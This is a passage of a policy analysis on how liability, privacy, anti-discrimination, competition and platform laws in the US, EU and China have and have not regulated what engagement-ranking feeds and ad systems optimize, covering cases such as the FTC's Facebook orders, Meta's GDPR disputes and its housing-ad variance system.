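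### Should recommendations keep their immunity?

Defenders of the immunity, including Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), deny that recommending can be separated from publishing. They argue that any service with more posts than fit on a screen must put something first, and that doing so is a recommendation. Even newest-first order favours people who post often. The majority in *Force* warned that Section 230 would protect almost nothing if services lost its protection for selecting and ordering content.

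They also rely on the reasoning of *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 case in which a federal appeals court first interpreted the statute. A service cannot screen millions of posts for legal problems, so if it faces liability for each one, it will restrict what people can say. A company that might have to defend any of its recommendations in court would have reason to bury whatever looks risky, such as an accusation of abuse against a powerful man, even if it was true or valuable.

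Critics reply that the volume of posts is a much better excuse for hosting posts unchecked than for recommending them. No company can check billions of posts, but it does not have to push any particular one to a million people, and it could check the relatively few that it spreads most widely. Critics also say the homepage comparison fails for a system that studies one person's behaviour and selects posts for that person without being asked. They see no reason why a company should claim its rankings as its own expression when the government tries to regulate them, but as somebody else's when an injured person sues. The Massachusetts judges added that in 1996 "publisher" was a term from defamation law, where liability depends on the content of what is published.

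The critics have the stronger textual argument, at least for claims that do not depend on the content of a post. Their practical case is weaker if the aim is to change what recommenders maximize. Under a rule like *Anderson*'s, a company would be exposed to liability for recommending a dangerous video whether its software chose the video for expected watch time or for expected satisfaction. The cheapest response would be to predict which items might lead to a lawsuit and lower their scores. The company could leave the rest of the scoring unchanged, and lawful posts that kept people scrolling would rank as high as before.

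A suit over the objective itself would need a different theory. The plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that a careful company, knowing what Facebook's data scientists knew by 2019, would not have weighted a comment thirty times as heavily as a like. She would also have to show that this weighting injured her, apart from any harm caused by the posts she saw as a result or by the hours she might have spent on the site anyway. The internal documents that could support the claim of carelessness are now coming out at trial. Proving the injury would probably require comparing people who used the same service under different weights, and the companies that run such tests hold the results.

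## Privacy law: rules on the data, not on the goal

To estimate how likely someone is to comment on a post, a platform needs records of what that person and similar people did before. Privacy law governs those records, whereas liability law concerns the items a feed shows. In Europe, privacy law therefore applied to nearly every personalized feed and ad system of the 2010s, including those that never showed anyone an unlawful post.

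The broadest such law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in May 2018 replaced a 1995 directive based on similar principles. It covers any use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A company must have a legal basis for using the data, must collect it for a stated purpose, and must not keep more than the purpose requires. It must also tell people what it does with their data, give them a copy if they ask, and in some cases stop using the data if they object.

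A feed usually ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, and these GDPR duties cover only the predictions, which the company needs personal data to compute. The company decides what its feed will favour by setting the weights, which are mostly the same for every user. The fact that a comment counts as much as thirty likes is not information about any particular person, so the GDPR does not directly cover it.

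### What the GDPR requires of a feed

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) explain how the EU's national data protection authorities interpreted the GDPR's rules on automated predictions about people. The GDPR defines profiling as automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour, and this includes estimating how long someone will watch a video. The authorities warned that profiling can restrict people to "their suggested preferences" and so undermine their freedom to choose books, music or newsfeeds. But the GDPR allows profiling as long as the company fulfils its duties.

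*Purpose limitation* is the privacy rule that comes closest to regulating what a system optimizes. A company that collects data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for an incompatible one. In the Working Party's example, an app uses people's location to find them restaurant discounts, then notices that they get home late and shows them ads for pizza delivery. That new use may require fresh consent. But a purpose is much broader than an optimization objective. "Suggesting videos you may like" is a purpose, and a company can pursue it by maximizing clicks, watch time or survey ratings. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximizing views to maximizing watch time, but it still used people's histories to suggest videos. A company making the same switch under the GDPR would probably not need a new legal basis.

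The duty to keep data accurate hardly conflicts with optimization either. The Working Party describes a surgery's computer that puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if he stays healthy, because it is only an estimate of probability. By the same logic, a forecast that someone will watch a video for four minutes need only be statistically sound. Engineers want sound forecasts anyway, because poor ones reduce engagement.

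People can also demand the data used to build their profile, the profile itself, and the categories the company has put them in. The company cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. A Facebook user could learn that the company thought she was interested in politics, but not necessarily how many points her angry comment was worth.

The GDPR requires personal data to be used fairly as well as transparently, and fairness is the more open-ended requirement. A regulator could argue that it is unfair to use someone's viewing history to keep them watching longer than they want. But the Working Party's guidelines did not develop the principle in that direction. Their examples of unfairness are about discrimination and bad deals, such as a broker that sold lists of financially vulnerable people to payday lenders.

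### Legal basis and the right to object

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and three of them matter for a commercial feed. The user may consent, the processing may be necessary to perform a contract with the user, or the company may have a *legitimate interest* that the user's interests and rights do not override.

The Working Party read the contract basis narrowly. An online shop needs a customer's card number and address to deliver an order, but it does not need a profile of the customer's tastes, even if the small print mentions one. To rely on legitimate interest, a company must do a balancing exercise that considers how detailed the profile is and how it affects the person. The Working Party thought companies would struggle to justify intrusive tracking for advertising on this basis, such as tracking people across many websites and devices.

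A recommender's objective could matter legally in the balancing exercise. If maximizing watch time harms people, that harm counts against the company's interest. But a company with valid consent does not have to do the exercise.

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to the use of their data, and this right is much stronger for ads than for posts. Anyone can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, without giving a reason. For other profiling, people can object only if the company relies on legitimate interest or a public task, and they must give grounds based on their "particular situation". The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A successful objection removes one person's data from the system, but the system still ranks posts by the same formula for everyone else.

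### Is an ad a significant decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. The Working Party interpreted this as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they never invoke it. Feeds and ad auctions make their choices without human review, so whether the prohibition covers them depends on how significantly those choices affect people.

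Typical examples of significant decisions are the automatic refusal of credit and the automatic rejection of a job applicant. On advertising, the Working Party wrote that in many typical cases a targeted ad does not have a similarly significant effect, such as when a fashion shop advertises to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. It said the answer could change depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what the people concerned expect and want, how the ad reaches them, and whether the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. For example, someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees ads for high-interest loans may borrow and fall further into debt.

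This passage is about ads, but the Working Party's general test could also apply to feeds. A decision may be significant if it can "significantly affect the circumstances, behaviour or choices" of a person, or if its impact is prolonged. An engagement-maximizing feed selects posts for their expected effect on behaviour, and ten years of using one could plausibly affect someone more than a single credit card refusal. But Article 22 refers to *a* decision, and a feed makes thousands, most of them even less important than the fashion ad.

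Even if Article 22 had applied to recommender systems, it would not have solved the problem. It allows the automated decisions it covers if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The company must then provide safeguards, such as a way to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision. These safeguards make sense for a loan, but it is hard to see what a user would gain from contesting one video in a feed when the same formula would choose the next ones.

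### The FTC and Facebook

The United States had no general privacy law comparable to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, instead relied mainly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In its first major case against Facebook, the FTC accused the company of telling people they could keep information private, then repeatedly allowing others to see it.

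The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected users' information and required it to run a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for twenty years. Facebook also needed users' express consent before sharing their non-public information with third parties beyond what their privacy settings allowed. No term of the order concerned ranking, and the consent clause did not stop Facebook from using the same information to rank posts or choose ads, because Facebook itself was not a third party.

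In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this order, mainly by letting outside apps collect data about their users' friends. The company agreed to pay $5 billion. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) puts this at about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. According to the FTC, a federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

The new order regulated more of how Facebook ran its business. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied. The terms the FTC (2019) announced also covered facial recognition, passwords and the supervision of outside apps, but none dealt with how Facebook ranked posts.

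The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) barred Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if people had supplied them only to secure their accounts, which removed one input from the ad system. The order also required a privacy review before Facebook introduced any new or modified product, service or practice, which could well include a new ranking formula. But the review concerned risks to the privacy, confidentiality and integrity of users' information. Suppose Facebook had conducted such a review before it gave comments thirty times the weight of likes in 2018. The reviewer would have checked what data the formula used and who had access to it, but would have had no reason under the order to ask which posts the formula would promote.

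The commissioners disagreed about whether this was enough, and approved the settlement by three votes to two. Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that Facebook's violations came from its business model. Since the company makes money from everything users do, he wrote, it "places a premium on the engagement that keeps people active on the platform". He objected that the settlement left Facebook's financial incentives unchanged and let the company decide how much data to collect, "as long as it creates a paper trail".

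The majority answered that the FTC enforces laws and can get only what it could win in court or negotiate. They believed Congress should decide how far companies may collect and make money from data. Wilson (2019) shared many of the public's concerns about these practices, but said that a case about one company's breach of an order was the wrong way to set standards for every platform. She noted that courts and Congress had reprimanded the agency for overstepping its powers.

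Chopra came closer than anyone else in this dispute to addressing the feed's objective, because he traced Facebook's conduct to what it earned from engagement. But the restrictions he found missing were on surveillance, advertising tactics, and the company's structure and incentives. Stricter limits on data would not have settled whether a feed should maximize comments, time spent or something else.

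### YouTube and children's data

In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and the state of New York to settle allegations that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without parental consent in order to target ads at them. The case arose under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires services to get that consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

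The settlement required YouTube to let channel owners label videos as made for children, to tell them about their legal duties, and to follow the rules on notice and parental consent. From January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalized ads on those videos, whoever was watching. A rule about data had substantially changed YouTube's ad business, but the settlement did not limit ranking children's videos by expected watch time. The FTC's children's privacy rule also let services use tracking identifiers without parental consent to personalize content, as long as they did not use them for other purposes such as behavioural advertising.

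In January 2024, the FTC proposed narrowing that exception by requiring companies to get parental consent before using such identifiers to maximize children's engagement. A privacy rule would then have restricted an optimization goal. The agency left the restriction out of the final rule in 2025, partly because it would also have affected prompts that are good for children.

### A feed with full consent

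A hypothetical video service records only what people do on the service itself. It never shares the data, nobody steals it, and everyone sees the same ads. Before signing up, each user reads and understands a plain notice that the company records what they watch and uses it to choose the videos that will keep them watching longest. Every user agrees freely and can later turn personalization off without losing their account. The service ranks videos by expected watch time alone.

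| Duty | How the imaginary service meets it |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Every user has consented |
| Purpose | The notice states it, and the company uses the data for nothing else |
| Minimization | The company deletes viewing records once they stop improving its predictions |
| Access | Users can download their records and their profile |
| Objection | Users can switch personalization off at any time |
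| Automated decisions | Article 22 probably does not apply, and explicit consent would satisfy it if the company adds the safeguards |
| Terms like those of the FTC's Facebook orders | The company makes no false promises, shares nothing and reviews each new product for privacy risks |

If the company replaced expected watch time with predicted satisfaction, it would have to reword the notice, but nearly everything else in the table would stay the same. A user who meant to watch for ten minutes and watched for three hours would have few grounds for complaint under data protection law, apart from an untested argument about fairness.

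Consent has some effect, because some people would refuse if a service stated its goal bluntly, though few services do. If adults understand the deal and accept it, it is reasonable to leave their own viewing unregulated. This argument is less convincing for everybody else, because people who make videos adapt to whatever the ranking rewards. If it rewards viewing time, they will make more videos designed to hold attention, and users who switched personalization off will find the same videos on the service.

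### Can limits on data starve the optimizer?

Defenders of the data protection approach can reply that a recommender's power is limited by its predictions, and that it cannot predict much about a person without data. A regulator who takes the data away does not need to know the recommender's objective or argue about what it should be.

An invented example shows how far this works. A service has equal numbers of football fans and gardeners, and can show each person one of three videos. The numbers are the average seconds each group would watch each video.

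| Invented video | Football fans | Gardeners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football highlights | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Pruning roses | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Car crash | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With personal data, the service shows football to the fans and roses to the gardeners, and gets an average of 55 seconds. Without it, everyone must get the same video. The best the service can do is 40 seconds, a loss of 27%. In general, if $t(u,i)$ is the time that user $u$ would spend on item $i$, and there are $n$ users, then

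$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_u \max_i t(u,i)\;\geq\;\max_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_u t(u,i)$$

The left side is the average time when the service chooses an item for each user separately, and the right side is the average when it must choose one item for all users. The difference is how much average time a service that maximizes time would gain from perfect information about its users.

The reply is therefore correct that less data makes the optimizer weaker. The service still maximizes watch time, though, and in this example it now shows everyone the car crash, which nobody saw before. Other numbers would give a better outcome, but restricting the data does not make that outcome more likely.

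### Meta's search for a legal basis

The most important test of this approach so far is the dispute over Meta's personalized ads in Europe. When the GDPR took effect, Facebook claimed that these ads were part of its contract with users and so did not require their consent. Privacy campaigners filed complaints the same day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin, at first accepted the contract argument in principle. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, the successor to the Article 29 Working Party, overruled the Irish regulator. In January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints, the Irish regulator announced fines of €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. The result was consistent with the Working Party's example of the online shop.

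Meta then switched to legitimate interest. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice largely ruled that out in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. The case began when Germany's competition authority barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and outside websites. The court held that a company can rely on a contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service, and that, without users' consent, Meta's interest in financing its network through personalized ads did not override their rights. Users must be free to refuse and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

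The judges also considered personalized content, which brought the case closer to the feed itself. They thought personalization was useful to users but did not appear necessary for a social network, and they left the final assessment to the German court. On that reasoning, Meta could not use its contract with users to justify a feed built on such combined data, though it might still have used consent. The enforcement that followed was mainly about ads.

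In November 2023 Meta offered European users a choice between personalized ads and a monthly subscription. A year later it lowered the price and added a free version with "less personalized ads", chosen based on what a person was viewing in that session and a few details such as age, gender and location. Users could not skip some of these ads for a few seconds. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in *Schrems v Meta* that even a company with a legal basis for processing personal data may not use all the data it holds for advertising, without limits on how long it uses the data or what type of data it uses.

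In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, for making users choose between paying and consenting to personalized ads. In December the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less data for less personalized ads.

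These cases show that a rule on the legal basis for using personal data can force a very large company to change its ad system, though slowly. Meta has less information for predicting whether users who choose the limited version will click or buy. The rulings did not require Meta to change its ad auction or the weights it uses to rank posts. The unskippable ads suggest that a platform with less data may try to make up the loss by taking more of the user's time.

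## Rules on ranking and design, before 2020 and since

Legislators wrote most liability and privacy law for other problems, and courts and regulators later applied it to feeds. A smaller group of rules dealt with ranking itself or the design of the product around it. Several predate 2020, so any exceptions to the claim that the law did not regulate the ranking objective should be among them.

Some of these rules limit how results differ between groups of people, or between a platform's own products and its rivals'. Others require a company to explain its ranking, offer a version without personalization, drop a feature such as endless scrolling, or look for harm before or after release. A rule on the objective would specify what a company may or may not maximize, for example by forbidding it to rank children's videos by expected watch time.

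### Who gets to see a housing ad

The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in selling, renting and advertising homes. In 2016 ProPublica reporters were able to run housing ads on Facebook that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities". For the next few years the argument was mostly about *targeting*, an advertiser's choices about who may see an ad. In March 2019 Facebook settled a group of lawsuits and agreed to stop advertisers of homes, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or ZIP code. Peter Romer-Friedman, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said the settlements had left out the issue he considered most significant. RISMedia quoted him calling it "the delivery algorithm, which determines who gets the advertisements".

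*Delivery* is the platform's part of the process. Facebook picks who will see the ad from among the people the advertiser has made eligible, using the auction that multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a response.

The *Charge of Discrimination* that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed against Facebook on 28 March 2019 covered ad delivery as well as targeting. HUD alleged that Facebook chose each ad's audience largely by predicting who would respond, and that the predictions used sex and close proxies for race and other protected characteristics, such as the pages people visited and where they went during the day. HUD argued that an advertiser who wanted a broad audience could not get one if the system expected some groups to ignore the ad, so Facebook's software would "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users".

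HUD used a 1968 law to object to who missed out on housing ads when Facebook maximized predicted engagement. The department did not ask Facebook to stop predicting clicks in general, but it is hard to find another US government action from before 2020 that came as close to addressing that objective.

### The experiment on skewed delivery

Facebook answered that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Six days after the charge, Ali, Korolova and colleagues published such evidence in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They bought hundreds of Facebook ads for a little over $8,500. In the main comparisons, they ran the ads at the same time, with the same audience and budget, and changed only the content. All the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook's system treated the content.

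Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from geography. North Carolina publishes voter records that include it. The researchers uploaded lists with only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others, then used Facebook's regional figures to estimate how many of each had seen an ad. (About a tenth of the ads went to people outside those regions, whose race they could not infer.)

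The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Racial differences were smaller for housing ads but still clear. The audience for luxury rentals was an estimated 27% white, compared with 49% for cheap houses for sale. The gender mix varied little between housing ads.

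To test whether the skew arose because Facebook noticed early on which users were clicking, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but the file still contained the picture. When all American adults were eligible, the ads with hidden "male" pictures reached audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those with hidden "female" pictures. Users could not have told these ads apart, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the pictures automatically. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures of a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. The gender balance of the two audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

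An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The audience for an identical ad was more than 55% men on the smallest budgets and less than 45% men on the largest, apparently because other advertisers bid more to reach women and low-budget campaigns lose those auctions.

This could have happened without anyone at Facebook intending it. The same software delivered an ad for country albums to an audience that was 80% white and one for hip-hop albums to an audience that was 13% white, which is what a record company pays for. Ali and colleagues did not claim that every skew is wrong, or that all lumber ads are delivered like theirs. They had also told Facebook to optimize for clicks, one of several goals an advertiser can choose. But the result undercut the March 2019 remedy, because if advertisers cannot narrow their audience, the platform's predictions determine more of who sees the ad.

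### A legal limit inside the auction

In June 2022, after a referral from HUD, the Justice Department sued Meta and settled within days. It called the suit its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act then allowed. The company earned that much in less than a minute, but it also had to build the Variance Reduction System, which changes how housing ads compete in the auction.

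The settlement defines *variance* as the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|e_g-d_g\right|$$

Here $g$ runs over the groups, such as men and women, $e_g$ is the group's share of all ad views that eligible people received in the past thirty days, and $d_g$ is its share of this ad's views. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but women receive 60% of this ad's views, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's views from women to men to remove the gap.

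In January 2023, the Justice Department announced a requirement covering most housing ads on Meta. By the end of that year, Meta had to reduce variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of those ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. Meta measures the variance while an ad is running and multiplies the advertiser's bid by an adjustment factor, in a formula that still includes the prediction of who will click. The factor makes the ad more likely to win auctions for a group it is reaching too little, or less likely for a group it is reaching too often.

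*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, hair products and college courses. The researchers labelled one ad in each pair as housing so that Meta would apply the correction. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline and estimated it by averaging the corrected ads, which are likely to lie close to their own average. The correction clearly changed who saw the ads, but only Meta's own data could establish how close it came to the true target. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, checks the calculations using figures that Meta supplies.

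The findings on cost do not depend on the baseline. The corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less than before. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because it reduces the gap without helping anybody.

The researchers also found gaps in the settlement. It counts views rather than people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. It also counts large and small ads equally, so Meta could in principle use its permitted failures on the largest campaigns. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but when the researchers labelled their ad as a job or credit ad, variance stayed above 10%.

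Court oversight ran to 27 June 2026. By then the government had begun to retreat from *disparate impact*, the doctrine that best suits such cases, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts. In August, HUD still described this as a proposal.

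### How a platform treats its rivals

In June 2017, two years before HUD intervened in a ranking, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search. Google had placed its own price-comparison service at or near the top of its results and had exempted it from the algorithms that demoted competing services. On average, the highest-ranked competitor appeared only on the fourth page. The Commission ordered Google to use the same processes and methods to place rival services as it used for its own. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024.

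The case concerned search, but the same principle would apply to a feed that favoured its owner's products. The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, made the principle a general rule by barring the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones from others. In March 2025 the Commission told Google that, in its preliminary view, Google Search was breaking that rule.

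The 2017 decision required a very large company to change its ranking, so ranking was within the law's reach in the 2010s. But the principle of equal treatment gives little guidance on what a ranking should favour. A competition authority would have no complaint under this principle if a video service used the same formula to score its own productions and everyone else's by expected watch time.

### Explaining the ranking

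In June 2019 the EU adopted a regulation on relations between online platforms and the businesses that use them, such as hotels on a booking site or traders on a marketplace. It applied from July 2020. Article 5 requires a platform to state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and why those parameters matter more than others. The platform must also say whether a business can pay to rank higher. It does not have to disclose its algorithm or details that would help someone manipulate the results.

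The rule protected traders and covered social media only where businesses used the service to offer goods or services to consumers. In 2024, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, extended the idea to users. Platforms must now explain in plain language the most significant criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. In late 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation, largely because newer laws overlap with it.

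How much these explanations reveal depends on how precise they have to be. A company could disclose that predicted comments count more than predicted likes "because they indicate meaningful interaction". That would have described Facebook's 2018 formula fairly, but it would not have revealed that a comment counted as much as thirty likes. A user who read it could leave the service or change a setting, but could not ask for a different weight.

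### Turning personalization off

China was first with a rule that lets people avoid personalization. Under Article 18 of its e-commerce law, in force from January 2019, a business that shows consumers search results for goods or services based on their interests or buying habits must also offer results that do not target their personal characteristics. Fines for violations could reach 500,000 yuan, around $70,000. But the law excludes news and video services, so it did not cover the feeds that most worried people.

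In the United States, Senator John Thune introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in late 2019, with sponsors from both parties. It would have required large platforms to tell users if they ranked content using personal data that users had not expressly supplied for that purpose, and to offer a version that did not use such data. Neither this bill nor its 2021 successor became law. In 2026, Meta's settlement with the states gave American teenagers something similar, a chronological option on Facebook and Instagram.

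Since August 2023, Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because this option was hard to find and Meta kept returning users to the personalized feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to keep users' choice in place.

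A feed without profiling need not be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so users who opt out of profiling still see what engages the most people, rather than what TikTok predicts will engage them in particular. The option changes the data used for ranking, but the company still chooses what the ranking maximizes. It probably helps most those people who want to follow friends but find strangers in their feed. It only helps people who use it, and most users of most software keep the default settings.

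### China and Toutiao

The Chinese government was able to act against news feeds without Article 18. Toutiao, a popular news app from ByteDance, which also created TikTok, used software to choose stories and presented itself as a technology business without editors. In December 2017 Beijing's internet regulator made Toutiao suspend several sections for a day. In April 2018 app stores removed Toutiao for three weeks on official orders, and the broadcasting regulator told ByteDance to permanently shut down its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi.

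Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, published an apology. He wrote that the company had relied too heavily on technology and had carried material that conflicted with socialist core values. He promised to build correct values into its products and to increase its number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

No other government had yet intervened in a feed so directly. The intervention took days, whereas the EU's case against Google had taken seven years. The officials objected to vulgar and politically unsuitable material. Judging by their public complaints, they did not object to holding people's attention with acceptable material. Still, Zhang's promise to put official values into the technology concerned what the software would favour, and it is the clearest example from before 2020 of a state pressing a company on that point.

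China later made this general law. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to promote mainstream values and let users switch off personalized recommendations. Article 8 also forbids algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Because the article applies to the model itself, it comes closer to regulating an engagement objective than any rule in Europe or the United States. But it does not define addiction or name a quantity that companies must stop maximizing, and a regulator with wide discretion decides what violates it.

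### Features that keep people scrolling

Other legislators focused on the parts of the product around the ranking. In July 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Social Media Addiction Reduction Technology (SMART) bill, which would have banned endless scrolling, most autoplay and rewards for continual use, such as badges for posting every day. Platforms would also have had to set a default limit of 30 minutes a day for each user, who could change it, and restore that limit every month. Two federal agencies could have banned further practices, which mattered because a company that still wanted to maximize time on site would have had an incentive to find features the bill did not mention. The Senate never voted on the bill.

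California's SB 976, passed in 2024, also regulates the feed itself, but only for minors. The law forbids platforms to give minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's verifiable consent, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. Platforms must turn personalization off by default and limit a minor's default feed to one hour a day, and by 2027 they must assess whether each user is a minor.

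The word "addictive" is misleading here, because the legislature was aiming at engagement but used personalization as a proxy for it. With some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it selects users' posts with information about the person viewing them. The definition therefore includes a feed that learned from a teenager's past answers which posts she was glad to have seen, but not one that showed every teenager in the state the most watched videos of the day.

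Meta, TikTok and Google argued that SB 976 violated their freedom of speech, and asked for an order blocking it while their lawsuit continued. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026. The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had treated moderation choices as protected expression. Davila agreed that a decision to ban posts about self-harm expresses a value judgment, but thought that ranking posts by what a user will probably watch does not. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, regardless of its executives' opinions.

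The companies' neutral-sounding account of their software thus counted against them, because if they maximize engagement without caring what engages people, they have no message for the First Amendment to protect. But the mirror is an odd comparison for upholding this law, since California would have much less reason to restrict a feed that only reflected children's interests. The state's case depends on the feed affecting children, such as by keeping them scrolling after they meant to stop. The comparison also leaves out the companies' choice of what to predict, such as the decision by Facebook's employees in 2017 that comments should count for far more than likes.

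If the feed carries only the users' speech, the companies also have a stronger claim to Section 230's protection when someone sues them over a recommendation, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. Davila did not discuss that question. The companies have appealed, and he has refused to suspend enforcement in the meantime. His decision was a preliminary assessment of their chances of winning, so the constitutional question remains open.

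European regulators have addressed addictive design through the Digital Services Act. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. In February 2026 it announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design breaks the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. TikTok might have to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. TikTok disputed the findings. A preliminary view imposes no penalty and the company can reply to it, but a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

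### Making the company look for harm

The Commission's case against TikTok rests on two articles of the Digital Services Act that have no real equivalent from before 2020. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal material and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, which may include testing and adapting their recommender systems. Independent auditors check compliance every year.

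This framework can apply to lawful material, which liability law hardly could. If giving comments a weight of thirty fills feeds with insults, and that damages political debate, a platform may have to reduce the weight even though every post is legal. The weakness is that the company makes the first assessment of harms that are hard to measure, and has plenty of room to argue about what is "reasonable". A regulator who disagrees has to show that the risk is real and that the recommender contributes to it.

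Article 34 also requires an assessment before a platform introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the addictive effect first, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. The case was easy in some ways because TikTok was openly paying for engagement and few users had come to depend on the feature. The ordinary feed encourages the same behaviour without vouchers, and investigating it took far longer.

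The EU nearly added stricter rules. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, did not list social media feeds among the *high-risk* systems, which must meet detailed requirements before they go on the market. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms. These systems would have needed documented risk management, human oversight and a formal conformity assessment before release. The final law of 2024 left them off the list and relied mainly on the Digital Services Act to manage their risks. The AI Act does ban certain manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but a feed that only predicts what someone will watch would not obviously meet that test.

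### Trials before release

The idea of testing feeds before release is older than either law. Mark Nitzberg and Olaf Groth proposed it in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials* (2019), an opinion piece published in Wired that August. Nitzberg was executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI alignment research group, which announced the piece in *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019).

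Nitzberg and Groth began by imagining two biochemistry students who invent a cold remedy in their kitchen. It works, but it permanently changes people's behaviour and makes them politically extreme. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, would never let it reach the market. They argued that feeds had reached billions of people without any comparable check, and that their designers had wrongly assumed that human tastes are fixed. Engineers test whether new code runs and whether it breaks the rest of the system, which Nitzberg and Groth compared to checking a drug for contaminants without testing its active ingredient.

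They wanted an agency with the FDA's authority and a staff that included psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers. It would examine some software closely and some hardly at all, much as the FDA treats medicines more strictly than food supplements. A new system would first run in a simulation that estimated its effects on society, such as resentment between groups or addiction to games. It would then go to a small group of users, and to everyone only if the results were good.

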